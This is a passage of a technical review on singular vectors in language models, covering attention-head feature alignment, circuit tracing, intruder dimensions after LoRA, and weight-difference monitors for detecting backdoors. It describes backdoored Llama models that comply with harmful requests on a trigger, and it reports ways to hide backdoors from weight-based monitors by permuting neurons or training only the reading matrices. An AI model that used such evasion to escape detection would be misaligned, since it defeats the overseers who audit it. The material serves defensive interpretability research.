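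Nobody can compare singular vectors with the true features of a language model, so Franco and colleagues tested what should follow if the two match. A head's score for a query r and a key s is a sum of parts, σₖ(r·uₖ)(vₖ·s), one for each singular term. If the singular vectors match features, a part should be large only when both features of its pair are present. A few parts should then account for most of the score, a pattern they call sparse attention decomposition. Because the softmax responds to differences between scores, they took the attended token's score minus the average score of the other tokens and split that difference into parts. This difference, the relative attention, is positive whenever the token gets more than an equal share of the attention.

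The Pythia-160M experiment compared checkpoints from throughout training, using one prompt from the indirect-object task and 12 heads that earlier work had identified as part of the circuit. The parts became sparser during training, much as in the toy model, and by the end one to four terms were typically enough to reach the full relative attention. In GPT-2 small, a small number of terms was also enough for most heads over 128 prompts. Not every Pythia head became strongly sparse, possibly because some respond to more features.

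Counting terms in this way can exaggerate sparsity, because negative parts cancel positive ones. If the six parts of a score were 5, 5, 5, −4, −4 and −4, the total would be 3, and a single part would be enough to reach it although all six are similar in size. But the researchers also computed

(average of |part|)² / (average of part²)

which is 1 when all parts are equally large and close to 0 when one part dominates. It would be 0.99 in this example. In Pythia, this measure fell during training too, so cancellation does not explain the trend.

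A few large singular values could have produced the same sparsity without any match to features. When Franco and colleagues tested this by rotating the singular vectors at random while keeping the singular values, the sparsity disappeared. In the original heads, the largest parts of the score also often came from terms with the smallest singular values, the opposite of what would be expected if the largest values dominated the score.

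The theorem may explain those small values. If a feature shares its direction with many others, Σ_X⁻¹ shrinks it, and a small singular value is enough for the head to detect it. But this explanation requires uneven features, the case in which the match between singular vectors and features is least certain.

The rotation control shows that Pythia's singular vectors have a specific relation to the tokens that the heads read. It is a better control than Millidge and Black's random matrices because it keeps each head's singular values. But it changes the singular vectors, which makes Ω a different matrix. As with the word lists from GPT-2, a stricter control would keep the head's actual matrix and split it along other directions, since directions slightly away from the singular vectors might give equally sparse scores.

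Sparsity also does not guarantee that singular vectors match features. In the two-feature example, the trained matrix has rank one, so the decomposition is as sparse as possible and a single term accounts for the whole score. The singular vector is still 53° from the feature. Sparse scores therefore support the claim that a head reads a few directions on a given input, but they do not show how close those directions are to the network's representations of the features.

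Franco and colleagues say that examining features directly in real models was outside their scope. They acknowledge that some singular vectors may follow directions that are simply overrepresented among the features. They also studied each head alone, but in a real layer several heads may divide features between them or detect one jointly. The Pythia heads came from a known circuit, so their sparsity may not be typical of the model.

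### Tracing circuits with singular vectors

Causal evidence comes from *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (Franco and Crovella, 2024), which used the match before anyone had proved it. Franco and Crovella traced signals backwards through GPT-2 small on 256 indirect-object prompts. For each head that put more than half its attention on one token, they split the score into its 64 terms and discarded the largest set whose sum was zero or less. Usually at most 20 terms remained, and often only two or three.

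The number of terms varied with the job of the head:

| Head | Job | Terms typically in use |
|---|---|---|
| 4.11 | Attends to the previous token | Mostly one |
| 8.6 | Inhibits the repeated name | About six |
| 9.9 | Moves the right name to the output | A larger but consistent set |
| 3.0 | Finds duplicate tokens | A broad range |

Head 3.0 is an exception. To detect that two tokens are identical, whatever they are, a head has to compare them along many directions. An identity matrix would do this well, but its singular vectors are arbitrary. The individual singular vectors of such a head may therefore have no meaning, even though its function is easy to state.

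The remaining terms define a subspace on the query side and another on the key side. Franco and Crovella measured how much each earlier head wrote into these subspaces, kept the heads responsible for most of the total, and repeated the procedure from those heads. They started from the three name movers, and the most frequent connections in the trace involved 21 heads. These included 11 of the 16 heads in the known circuit that the trace could have reached, for a precision of 0.52 and a recall of 0.69. When they skipped the SVD and traced the full residual vectors, the trace missed most of the known heads.

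To test a connection, they removed the part of the earlier head's output that lay in the later head's subspace, or added a second copy of it. Removing it usually reduced the model's preference for the correct name, and doubling it usually increased the preference, although the residual vector barely changed. But when they removed certain connections into head 9.6, the head's attention fell as expected and the model did slightly better.

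For comparison, they removed or doubled the output along an equal number of the later head's other singular vectors, chosen at random. This was a weak comparison, because those vectors came from terms that together added nothing to the score. The experiment is still good evidence that the selected subspaces carry signals the task depends on, but like other deletion experiments, it doesn't test the individual vectors within them.

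Franco and Crovella made the search more precise in 2025 by introducing relative attention. The poster for that work, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, defines the problem as finding the smallest subspace, and the smallest set of earlier components writing to it, without which the head would not have attended to the token. Interventions on these signals again affected performance. They also found control signals that cause attention sinks, acting through the attended token in GPT-2 and the attending token in Gemma-2-2B. Some of the singular vectors involved are nearly the same in many heads. The theorem does not address this coordination because it concerns a single head.

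Relative attention, a linear substitute for the softmax, caused the traces to include irrelevant components. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) replaced it with the softmax itself. The paper's method, ACC++, treats each combination of an earlier component and a singular direction as a separate candidate signal. It estimates how much each candidate contributes to the attention and removes the strongest ones until the attention falls below a threshold. On the indirect-object task, the average number of connections fell from 639 to 154 in GPT-2 small and from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma-2-2B. So most of the connections in the 2025 traces were not needed to explain where the heads attended.

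Most of the remaining signals used a single singular direction. This is closer to what the alignment theorem predicts than the sets of up to 20 terms in the first study. But ACC++ considers only singular directions, so it could not have found a better direction between two of them. For models with rotary encoding, ACC++ applies the rotation to the tokens instead of the matrix, which leaves one set of singular vectors per head.

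Franco, Rohr and colleagues also had a language model describe the signals and a judge model check each description against new text. A statistical test classed 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small as interpretable, compared with 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2-2B. The test measures only whether a description does better than chance, and Heap and colleagues found that automatic descriptions of directions can score well even in networks with random weights. The lower share in Gemma, the largest of the three models, gives some reason to doubt that singular vectors match features as well in bigger models, though Gemma's signals may also be harder to describe.

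Franco, Rohr and colleagues found that head 9.9 in GPT-2 small received very different signals depending on which of the two names came first, with a negative cosine similarity between them. They infer two mechanisms, in which several heads mark the indirect object as the second item of a pair when it comes second, and the model relies on more general cues about structure when it comes first. There may be a simpler explanation. Merullo and colleagues had found that the inhibition channel into this head is positive for one order of names and negative for the other, and a single axis that changes sign would also produce a negative similarity.

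## Singular vectors of the change made by fine-tuning

All the matrices discussed so far belong to a single model. Developers often fine-tune a trained model by training it further on a smaller set of examples. An analyst who has both versions can decompose the difference between their weight matrices, ΔW = W_tuned − W_base.

Subtracting the base weights from the fine-tuned weights removes whatever the two models share. Suppose the base matrix is diag(10, 5) and fine-tuning adds 0.5uuᵀ, with u = (0.6, 0.8). The leading singular vector of the fine-tuned matrix is within 3° of the base matrix's, so the fine-tuned matrix's SVD hardly shows the change. The SVD of the difference has a single term, whose singular vector is u.

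The change may also need few directions. For a layer that computes Wx, the gradient of the loss with respect to W is gxᵀ, where g is the gradient with respect to the layer's output. If training keeps repeating one input x, the steps add up to

ΔW = −η(g₁ + g₂ + …)xᵀ

where η is the step size. This is one rank-one term. Its left singular vector is the direction the layer learned to write, and its right singular vector is the input it learned to respond to. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, offer this idealized case as intuition for using the singular vectors of ΔW to find hidden behaviours. Real fine-tuning uses many inputs, but training for one narrow behaviour may push in similar directions again and again.

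### From singular vectors to monitors

The method mainly targets backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. In each layer, it decomposes ΔW for the two matrices that write to the residual stream, the attention output matrix and the MLP output matrix, and keeps the first 20 left singular vectors of each. It runs ordinary chats through the fine-tuned model and records the lowest and highest cosine similarity between the model's activations and each vector. The monitor flags any new input whose similarity to one of the vectors falls outside that vector's range.

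With t directions and n − 1 calibration samples, the chance of a false alarm on a new ordinary sample is at most about 2t/n. Along each direction, the new sample's value is equally likely to take any of the n ranks, and it raises an alarm only if it is the lowest or highest.

In one backdoored model, the twelfth singular vector from layer 4's attention output cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, whether or not the request was harmful. Eleven directions had larger singular values, so this is another case where the size of a singular value is a poor guide to the direction's effect. Principal component analysis of the activations also separated the prompts when the sample included 313 prompts with the trigger, but not when it included only 10.

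The backdoored models were all versions of Llama 2 7B that complied with harmful requests when they saw the trigger. The developers had used full fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from poisoned human feedback, or LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains only a low-rank change to each matrix:

| Training | Trigger | Flagged from the prompt (%) | Flagged by the end of the answer (%) | False positives on ordinary chats (%) |
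|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One word | 100 | 100 | 0.36 |
| LoRA | Three words together | 100 | 100 | 0.38 |
| LoRA | Any of three words | 27.3 | 66.7 | 0.24 |
| LoRA | Phrase about the current year | 100 | 100 | 0.42 |
| LoRA | Phrase about OpenAI | 97.0 | 100 | 0.20 |
| Full | One word | 100 | 100 | 0.56 |
| Full | Two words together | 100 | 100 | 0.59 |
| Full | Either of two words | 93.1 | 93.3 | 0.60 |
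| Poisoned feedback | One string | 99.7 | 99.8 | 0.70 |

Zhong and Raghunathan's summary of these results, 93% to 100%, leaves out the third row. They attribute that failure to the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in the calibration chats, so the monitor treated them as normal. But when they retrained the model with rare trigger words, the share flagged by the end of the answer rose only to 69.7%. Common trigger words therefore explain little of the shortfall on that measure.

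The quality of the training data also mattered. In an earlier version of the study, the fully fine-tuned models were trained on a small, inconsistent dataset and often wrote incoherent text. The monitor flagged 99%, 56% and 73% of their answers for the three kinds of trigger. It did much better on models retrained on cleaner data, but an attacker might not use clean data.

They also tested three models whose developers had tried to remove knowledge or abilities. The monitor flagged 91% of answers about Harry Potter in one model, 95% of answers on harmful topics in another, and 36% of answers on hazardous biology and cybersecurity in the third. False-positive rates were between 0.7% and 1.8%.

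To test causation, they removed the component along a flagged direction from the activations. This raised the third model's score on a test of hazardous biology from 31.2% to 56.2%, recovering about three quarters of the loss from its score of 63.7% before the knowledge was removed. However, this required ranges so narrow that the monitor also flagged 8.5% of ordinary inputs. At a false-positive rate of 0.9%, the score reached only 39.7%. The same treatment largely failed on the Harry Potter model, which named the series correctly but credited it to R.L. Stine.

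### What the comparisons test

The evidence for subtracting the base weights is strong. With subtraction, the monitor flagged 98.7% to 100% of triggered prompts on the five models trained with poisoned feedback. When Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the fine-tuned matrices without subtracting the base, the rate ranged from 6.4% to 100%, with false positives near 10%. On two of the models, the monitor then did no better than flagging prompts at random.

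A simpler baseline used the length of the difference between the two models' activations. At a false-positive rate of 2%, it detected between 11.5% and 97.4% of triggered prompts. It also flagged 39% to 85% of harmful prompts that had no trigger, because safety training had changed the activations too. BEAT, an existing method that needs only the model's outputs, detected at most 32% of triggered prompts at the same false-positive rate.

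As with the word lists from GPT-2, no published study appears to have compared the singular vectors with randomly rotated vectors from the same subspace. The monitor's success is therefore evidence that the subspace is useful for monitoring, but it doesn't show how much using the singular vectors as axes contributes. In a post about the work, *weight diff svd for llm monitoring*, Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that their method "assumes weight SVD as the right basis" and cannot handle superposition.

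The spectrum also gives only candidate directions for a backdoor, and it takes activations on actual inputs to show whether any of them matters. Someone auditing a model before release needs sample text that contains the trigger, since otherwise no transcript will reveal what the direction does. A monitor needs calibration text without the trigger, because activations caused by the trigger would otherwise be counted as part of the normal range.

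### Reading the difference without triggered inputs

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tried to identify a backdoor's hidden behaviour without running inputs that contained the trigger. They planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, one of them in two ways, which gave six models. They also trained a second version of each model to behave like the base model on prompts without the trigger, for 12 settings in all. They applied token reading to the first four left singular vectors of each writing matrix's ΔW.

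Reading a vector directly as tokens ignores later layers, so they also multiplied each vector by an estimate of how those layers transform it on average. With the best estimate, a word naming the behaviour ranked higher in all 12 settings, and such a word was among the top ten tokens in 11 of them. However, the researchers knew which words to look for, while an auditor would have to pick them out of many lists.

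On the ordinary backdoors, comparing the two models' output probabilities worked as well as any other method. Weight-based methods had an advantage when training had suppressed the backdoor's traces on ordinary text, because this hid the behaviour from comparisons of outputs and activations but hardly affected the best weight-based methods.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. These controls exposed two false detections. For one backdoor, the word lists contained refusal words, but so did the control's lists. In the other case, the right singular vectors of ΔW for matrices that read from the stream often pointed to the trigger, but they did so just as strongly in the control. Fine-tuning had taught the model to read the trigger phrase whether or not the phrase activated a backdoor.

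*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) likewise uses harmless fine-tunes of the same base for comparison. Such comparisons also matter for detectors that don't use singular vectors. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), simple statistics on the size of the LoRA changes perfectly separated backdoored from clean versions of a small Qwen model, so an analyst who only has to sort models may not need the SVD. But size can also reflect how someone made an edit rather than what it does, and *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) cites an audit whose weight signal responds to any low-rank edit.

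Subtraction also assumes that both models store their weights in the same order. Suppose two neurons have output columns a and b, and someone swaps the neurons, moving their input and output weights together. The model computes the same function, but the columns of ΔW are now b − a and a − b. Its only singular vector on the writing side lies along b − a, which reflects the swap and nothing the model learned. Petrowitsch and colleagues hid backdoors from the weight-based methods by permuting neurons, or by training only the matrices that read from the stream, which leaves ΔW at zero in the writing matrices. The output and activation comparisons still detected the backdoors. Zhong and Raghunathan note that shuffling makes ΔW suspiciously large. An auditor could probably undo a plain permutation by matching each neuron to its closest counterpart, but the writing matrices would still show no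 sign of a backdoor trained only into the reading matrices.

### Fine-tuning on many behaviours

Companies usually fine-tune chat models on many behaviours at once, so ΔW no longer reflects one obvious subject. Zhong and Raghunathan passed a million chats through each of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each direction, GPT-5.1 summarized ten transcripts from each end of the range in at most ten words.

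Some summaries were specific. All three models had directions related to prompts for Midjourney, an image generator, and OLMo's public training data did contain such prompts. Qwen had 26 summaries that mentioned emojis, compared with one for OLMo and two for Llama. On 50 prompts where emojis would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. Qwen's higher count fits its more frequent emoji use, but the counts for OLMo and Llama don't predict the large difference between them. The researchers compared the models with one another rather than with their base models, so the test doesn't show that fine-tuning caused Qwen's preference for emojis.

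The number of directions for a topic did not match its share of the training data either. Politics made up 3.7% of OLMo's supervised examples but appeared in no summary, while Midjourney made up 0.13% and appeared in three. Zhong and Raghunathan reply that a topic can be in the training data without changing the model's behaviour much, and they treat behaviour as the main check.

Many summaries were vague. About half of those for OLMo and Llama, and two thirds of those for Qwen, contained the word "multilingual". Others described where the text broke off, partly because the researchers had cut each transcript at its most extreme token. The ten transcripts for one Llama direction covered Chinese politics, programming, Japanese translation and the First World War, but the direction looked political if one read only the most extreme transcript.

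One would expect this when behaviours write along overlapping directions. The leading singular vector of ΔW can then lie midway between the directions of two behaviours, as with the two stacked attention heads. Monitoring along that vector could detect either behaviour but would not show which one was present.

### New leading singular vectors after LoRA

How far fine-tuning spreads its change depends on the method as well as the data. LoRA replaces W with

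W + (α/r)BA

where B has r columns, A has r rows, and α sets the strength. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the SVDs of whole matrices before and after training. They call a singular vector of the new matrix an intruder dimension if its cosine similarity with every old singular vector is below a threshold.

The researchers studied RoBERTa-base on six classification tasks and public versions of Llama models trained on mathematics, code or instructions. Among the ten leading singular vectors of each matrix, LoRA produced many intruders at low ranks, and full fine-tuning produced almost none. At rank 2,048, the LoRA model trained on mathematics had no intruders. For code, however, the two methods produced similar numbers of intruders when counted across all singular vectors.

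To test what the intruders do, they shrank the leading one in each matrix after training and left the other terms unchanged. They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on the kind of text used for pretraining:

| Model and task | LoRA rank | Strength kept | Change in task accuracy (%) | Reduction in forgetting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, duplicate questions | 8 | 70% | 0.0 | 33.2 |
| RoBERTa, entailment | 1 | 70% | −0.6 | 11.0 |
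| Llama 2 7B, mathematics | 256 | 30% | −0.1 | 33.3 |
| Llama 2 7B, mathematics | 16 | 30% | −15.0 | 46.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, code | 16 | 70% | −0.1 | 13.2 |

Shrinking a neighbouring singular vector from pretraining, with a similar singular value, increased forgetting instead, so the benefit did not come from shrinking just any large term. But with rank-one LoRA, shrinking the intruder is nearly the same as shrinking the whole update, so the benefit may have come from bringing the model closer to its base. A stricter control would shrink the update by the same amount along other directions.

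### When intruders appear

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, explain the difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning by how concentrated the update is. Take a square matrix with p singular values σᵢ and add a rank-one update of strength θ in a random direction. A new singular value z above the old ones satisfies approximately

(1/p) Σ z/(z² − σᵢ²) = 1/θ

Setting z just above the largest σᵢ gives the smallest θ that should produce an intruder. Across 18 LoRA models, this predicted threshold was within a factor of two of the measured threshold in 82% of layers. The cruder rule that θ must exceed the largest singular value was that close in 71% of layers, but it ranked the layers slightly better.

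Full fine-tuning effectively spread the change over about 385 directions per matrix in Qwen2.5-7B and 345 in Llama-3.1-8B. The strongest new direction typically reached less than 1% of the threshold. The change would therefore not appear among the leading singular vectors of a fully fine-tuned matrix, which is why the monitors need to subtract the original weights first. Even after subtraction, 20 vectors would contain only about 5% of a change spread evenly over 385 directions. Real spectra are uneven, so the share is probably higher, but much of the change from a broad fine-tune could still lie outside the monitored directions.

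Xie and Alanwar also tested whether forgetting depends on more than the size of the update. They strengthened the LoRA updates either in layers above the threshold or in layers below it, keeping the total update size equal. In Mistral 7B, strengthening the layers above the threshold raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 4.9 to 9,340, while strengthening those below raised it to 39. In Qwen and Llama, the damage differed by a factor of only about 1.5. The test used updates at several times their trained strength in some models, and it compared whole layers rather than singular vectors within them.

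Their attempt to reduce forgetting suggests that the overall size of the change matters more. Limiting the change in each Mistral layer according to its threshold cut the rise in perplexity from 4.71 to 1.77. A uniform reduction of the same average strength worked about as well, and halving the learning rate alone cut the rise to 1.12. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) similarly reports that, after a search over learning rates, full fine-tuning could learn more and forget less than LoRA. Shuttleworth and colleagues had found that LoRA usually forgets less, but that high learning rates could reverse this.

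The number of intruders is also a rough measure of what fine-tuning changed. *VeFA* (2025) found intruders in versions of RoBERTa-large fine-tuned with LoRA, but the number in a layer did not always match how much of the update they accounted for.

A new singular vector also need not represent a new feature. If the old left singular vectors span the whole output space, every intruder is a combination of them. A random direction in Llama 2 7B's 4,096-dimensional residual stream would have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.06 with any of them, so it would easily count as an intruder. *On the Simplicity-Similarity Tradeoff of LoRA and Full Fine-Tuning* reports that LoRA favours features already common in the pretraining data. LoRA can do this and still produce intruders if it combines familiar features into a direction that was not close to any of the old singular vectors.
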